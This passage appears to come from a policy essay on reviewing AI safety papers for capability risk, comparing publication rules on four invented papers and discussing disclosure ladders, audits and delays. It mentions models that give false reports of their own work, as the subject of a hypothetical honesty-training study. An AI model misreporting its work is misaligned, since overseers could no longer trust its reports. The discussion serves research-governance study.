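The subject rule shortens the draft treaty's list, and the weighing rule is close to what Chris Olah described at Anthropic. The limit of 1.5 is arbitrary, as any such number would be.

Now take four invented papers, and assume that no company already has the findings:

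- **The honesty paper.** A university group trains a general-purpose model to describe its own work truthfully. A second model compares each report with a log of what the main model did, and penalizes false statements. False reports fall from 12% to 3%. Programming scores also rise, by as much as 1.2 times the training compute would have raised them.
- **The interpretability paper.** Researchers examine finished transformers and find that only one attention head in twenty retrieves information from far back in a long document. Their last paragraph suggests replacing the other heads with something cheaper. Nobody has built such a model.
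- **The evaluation paper.** A nonprofit tests whether models can do AI research unaided, and the best one completes 41% of 300 tasks. The authors want to release the tasks and the programs that grade them.
- **The efficiency paper.** A start-up has found a way of choosing training data that halves the compute needed. The introduction says that cheaper training will let safety researchers run more experiments, but the paper reports no safety experiments.

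| Rule | Honesty | Interpretability | Evaluation | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Publish | Publish | Publish with tasks | Publish, if the reviewer believes the introduction |
| Subject | Restrict | Publish | Publish with tasks | Restrict |
| Measured gain | Publish | Publish | Publish with tasks | Restrict |
| Weighing | Probably publish | Reviewers may split | Publish, but tasks doubtful | Restrict |
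| Separable detail | Publish results, withhold recipe | Publish | Publish scores, withhold tasks | Restrict |

### Where the verdicts differ

The efficiency paper is the easiest case. A reviewer would misjudge it only by going by intent, which may even be sincere. Removing the recipe under the detail rule would leave little of the paper, and competitors could still learn where to look from the bare claim that better data selection can halve compute.

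The rules differ most on the honesty paper. A reviewer who judges by subject restricts it because it describes a new training method. One who measures the gain publishes it because 1.2 is below the limit, although the gains from many such papers would add up. One who weighs benefits against risks would probably publish it too, unless they doubt that truthful reports from today's models will reduce the danger from later ones.

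The detail rule has a serious drawback here, though it looks like a sensible compromise. The method reduces deception only if the companies that train models adopt it, and those same companies would get the capability gain. Giving the full method only to academic safety groups would let them check the result but would not make any widely used model more honest.

Reviewers who apply the subject rule or the gain rule to the interpretability paper find no new method or trained model. Those who weigh effects might remember that research on induction heads helped the designers of H3, and disagree about how likely that is to happen again. Cutting the last paragraph would achieve little, because readers could still infer the more efficient design from the finding that most heads ignore distant text.

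Everyone would publish the evaluation's scores, but there is disagreement about publishing the tasks, which developers could use to train a model to do AI research. The gain rule doesn't cover the tasks because the authors didn't train anything. The detail rule works best on this paper because readers can interpret the scores without seeing the tasks. Outsiders would still need a way to check that the tasks are fair, so the authors could publish a few examples and give vetted testers the full set.

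### How authors could get round the rules

An author can satisfy the intent rule just by rewriting the introduction. Avoiding the subject rule takes slightly more work. For example, the honesty group could present its second model as a tool for evaluating reports and leave developers to realize that they can train against it. A reviewer could hardly call this dishonest, because it fairly describes half the work.

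Authors can pass the gain rule, which looks the most objective, without reporting any false numbers, for example by testing at a small scale. Gundlach and colleagues analysed the switch from an older rule for dividing compute between model size and data to the Chinchilla rule. The two rules perform similarly at the compute levels where researchers worked out the older one. At 2023 levels, they estimate that the newer rule gives a gain of about 3.7. Authors who had tried it only on small models might truthfully have reported a gain below 1.5.

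Authors can also choose a convenient baseline. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the same series of models can show exponential progress against one reference and none against another. The start-up could compare its data method with its own unpublished, half-improved version and report a gain of 1.4 instead of 2. It could also split the method into two papers, each reporting a gain of 1.4, since 1.4 × 1.4 is about 2.

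A review body could set the baseline itself and require tests at more than one scale. Suppose a method shows a gain of 1.1 at 10¹⁹ operations and 1.3 at 10²⁰. If the gain keeps growing by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, then at 10²⁴ operations it will be

1.3 × (1.3/1.1)⁴ ≈ 2.5.

That projection is well over the limit, but it extends a trend from two points across a ten-thousandfold increase in compute. When Gundlach and colleagues tested individual changes on small transformers, most gave about the same gain at every scale they tried. A body that relied on such projections would therefore restrict some papers because of noise.

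The weighing rule gives authors a reason to choose a safety test on which more capable models score higher. Ren and colleagues note that researchers commonly use TruthfulQA in experiments on deception, although its scores mostly track general ability. The honesty group could report an improvement on TruthfulQA that came entirely from the capability gain. A reviewer should prefer tests on which more capable models do no better. One is MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that measures harmful and power-seeking behaviour. Its safety scores had a correlation of −49.9% with capability.

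*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a newer example, tests how well models apply human rights to people's actual lives. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 raised the capability score by 0.71 but lowered the harm score, on which higher is safer, by 0.09. If the honesty method improved results on a test like that, greater capability would be an unlikely explanation.

The detail rule makes it easy for authors to withhold too little or too much. A group eager for credit could leave enough detail in the graphs for an expert to reconstruct the recipe, and a company could withhold commercial secrets by calling them dangerous.

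### Publishing a finding without its recipe

The detail rule is already in use for some evaluations of AI companies. In November 2026 the nonprofit METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

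METR had kept the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than undisclosed redactions, but readers still lose a good deal, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret it as a whole, and an outsider might have reached a different conclusion.

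*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes limits on what authors may conclude from evidence that readers can't see. If publishing the evidence would be risky, a confidential panel or approved auditors would examine it. If that isn't feasible either, authors could mention the evidence as context but could not use it to claim that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release. Because authors may understate how sensitive their material is, or overstate it to avoid releasing anything, reviewers would check that the level of secrecy fits the claim.

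Navaie offers a more detailed version in a proposed code for safety research. It includes a "disclosure ladder" with four levels:

- **L0, public.** Authors release the code, the evaluation procedure and the overall results, along with the data where the law allows.
- **L1, public with redactions.** Authors remove prompts, weights or attack details that bear on capability, and record why.
- **L2, controlled access.** Vetted outsiders, such as people trying to replicate the result, receive the sensitive material under agreed terms.
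- **L3, delayed release.** Authors announce what they are holding back and why, and release it once the risk has fallen or safeguards exist.

The interpretability paper fits L0. The evaluation's scores could be released at L1 and its tasks given to vetted testers at L2. The honesty recipe could also go to chosen groups at L2. The efficiency paper comes closest to L3, but it is unclear which safeguard its release would wait for. It would be more practical to release it once the method appears in public code, since little would then be left to protect.

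Navaie compares the ladder to how drug companies publish trial protocols and data on side effects but not how they synthesize the drug. The comparison fits evidence that a model is safe or dangerous well, but it fits the efficiency paper poorly because almost all of that paper is the equivalent of synthesis instructions.

### Who has to prove what

Navaie also sets out how to decide whether authors may withhold something. A committee meets for each restriction, with at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer unconnected with the study and an outside expert. For claims that will justify deploying a model or making a government decision, Navaie wants a standing body that keeps minutes. The committee fills in a form with five parts:

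1. who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale;
2. how plausible and how serious the harm is;
3. whether redaction or controlled access would be enough;
4. which level of the ladder applies;
5. a date or condition for reconsidering.

A missing part is a reason to refuse the restriction, so whoever wants secrecy bears the burden of proof. Navaie worries that authors will use "infohazard" as an excuse to hide weak evidence. In publication review, the author usually wants to publish and the reviewer asks for secrecy, so the lead researcher's seat on the committee would go to the paper's defender. The first question would also need rewriting, because a cheaper training method does its harm through ordinary use. Reviewers would have to say which developers would gain from the method and how much sooner they would have a more capable model.

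Nearly every interpretability paper will be published if reviewers bear the full burden of proof, since nobody can prove that a hint about improving capabilities will matter. Putting that burden on authors will block most new alignment training methods, because no author can prove that developers won't find a use for them. A reasonable compromise would leave the burden on reviewers unless the authors' own tests show a gain above the limit, in which case the authors would have to explain why the paper is still worth publishing. Reviewers who remain unsure could use the error cutoff, which compares the chance of danger with the harm of a wrong restriction.

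Under Navaie's code, people can appeal a restriction if it is too broad, if the committee wasn't independent enough, or if the restriction is still in force after its review date. At least half the members of the second committee must be new. Challenges go through a public channel, so both the author and other researchers can bring them. That helps when the author is a company that would be happy to keep its work secret.

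A public log would record each restriction, the level applied, the kinds of material withheld and the review date, and the committee members would sign it by name. For the efficiency paper, competitors could learn nearly as much from an entry reading "data-selection method" beside the start-up's name as from the abstract. To avoid this, a review body could publish its entries in batches, under broad headings and without authors' names. It could give the authors fuller reasons in private, since they already know the finding, but would have to leave out anything it had learned from other companies.

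### What Navaie's two scorers agreed on

Navaie's code contains eight principles of good practice, such as releasing code, reporting failures and getting independent checks. Eight influential alignment papers received a score on each principle: 0 if the practice was absent, 1 if it was partly there and 2 if the paper met the standard. A second person scored three of the papers, and the two people gave the same score in 20 of 24 cases (83%). Navaie reports an agreement score of 0.79, but the scorers' task differed from a reviewer's, so the result doesn't show that reviewers apply written criteria consistently.

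The figure of 0.79 is a weighted Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = 1 − D_observed / D_expected

D is the average squared difference between the two people's scores, so a 0 against a 2 counts four times as much as a 0 against a 1. D_expected is the value of D expected by chance, given how often each person used each score. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. A result of 0.79 means the two people disagreed 21% as much as chance would predict. Navaie warns that the sample is very small and takes the result only as a sign that someone besides the author can use the scoring guide.

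The scorers looked for visible practices and were not asked whether a paper would make AI more capable. Four of the eight papers were about learning from human preferences, including the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. The scores for these four don't reflect the dispute over how much RLHF sped up AI progress.

Measuring agreement about capability risk would require giving two panels the same manuscripts and having each panel mark the dangerous ones. The percentage of papers they agreed on would be misleading, because two panels that each flagged a random 2% of papers would agree on about 96% (0.98² + 0.02²). Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be zero.

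### Audits of blocked and released papers

Navaie proposes checking published work at random, so that authors can't predict who will be checked. A review body would also need to check the papers it blocked. In the invented year of 1,000 safety papers, suppose the body blocked all 212 that its reviewers flagged, 196 of them harmless. If auditors reread a random 50 of the blocked papers, about 46 would be harmless. If the auditors judged better than the original reviewers, the body would quickly learn that it was restricting too much.

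Finding the dangerous papers that were released would be much harder, because there were only four among the 788 released. Auditors who reread 50 at random would have a 77% chance of finding none of the four, and they would have to reread about 415 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Waiting a year might take less effort. Auditors could then trace which released papers developers had used, at least in models whose makers describe their methods. They could also check whether anyone else had published a blocked finding. If so, the restriction may have delayed the finding only briefly and denied the authors credit. Wasil and colleagues recommend that AI companies store withheld findings in private, time-stamped repositories. A public body could do the same, so authors could later prove they were first.

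### What a six-month hold costs

Navaie's procedure requires a date or condition for reconsidering a restriction but sets no deadline for the first decision. A slow decision can matter a lot in AI, where capabilities change quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) over a hold of t months, or about 3.2-fold in six months. If the trend continued, the longest horizon would go from 27 hours to about 86 in that time, which is more than two working weeks. The horizon would grow about 1.5-fold during a 60-day hold, like the one in Adleman's grant, and about 9% during a two-week hold.

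The doubling time seems fairly reliable as a description of METR's own tests. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If the same margin applies to 3.6 months, a six-month hold covers growth of between 2.9-fold and 3.6-fold. The horizons are less certain, because a systematic error as large as the differences between the people tested would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be 12 hours or 62.

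A stronger objection is that the tests don't represent real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons projected from METR's results with figures from inside two companies. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly than the projections did from June to October. If ability at real work doubled only once a year, it would grow 1.4-fold during a six-month hold.

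How much a delay matters also depends on the finding. The interpretability paper describes something common to many transformers and would probably be almost as useful six months later, whereas an evaluation score applies to only one model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 before December, so an evaluation of Fable 5 held for six months would have described a superseded model.

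Reassuring results are the most likely to be out of date by the time they are published. If evaluators find that a model can't do something dangerous, six months of progress may make that finding false before it appears, whereas a warning that a model can do it will probably hold for later models too. The risk with the honesty method is instead that it might no longer work on the newest models, and outsiders would have had no chance to find out.

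Safety researchers also have limited time to use each generation of models. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if progress is twice as fast, models at each capability level can help safety research for only half as long before better ones replace them. A hold on a paper about how to use or study those models takes up part of that time.

Published evaluations are often out of date even without a hold. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined thousands of papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine and law. In the median paper, the tested models were 10.45 points behind the best public model at the time of testing, on an index that combines many capability tests. That gap is larger than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about 4 points a year. Among the 746 papers that gave their testing date, the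 gap was 3.52 points, so the larger figure may partly reflect guesses about when the other papers' tests took place.

In about half of the abstracts, the conclusions were about "AI" in general rather than the models tested, so readers could easily mistake a delayed result for one about current systems. A review body should at least require any paper it has delayed to state the model versions and test dates prominently.

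Wasil and colleagues prefer delay because a reviewer can always release a paper later. That reason is weaker for findings like these, because a late release may be worth very little. A review body could set itself a deadline of 14 days for evaluation results and 60 for training methods, with automatic release of any paper it hadn't decided on by then. An overworked body might then restrict whatever it hadn't finished reading, so it should have to complete all five parts of the form even for a restriction issued on the last day.
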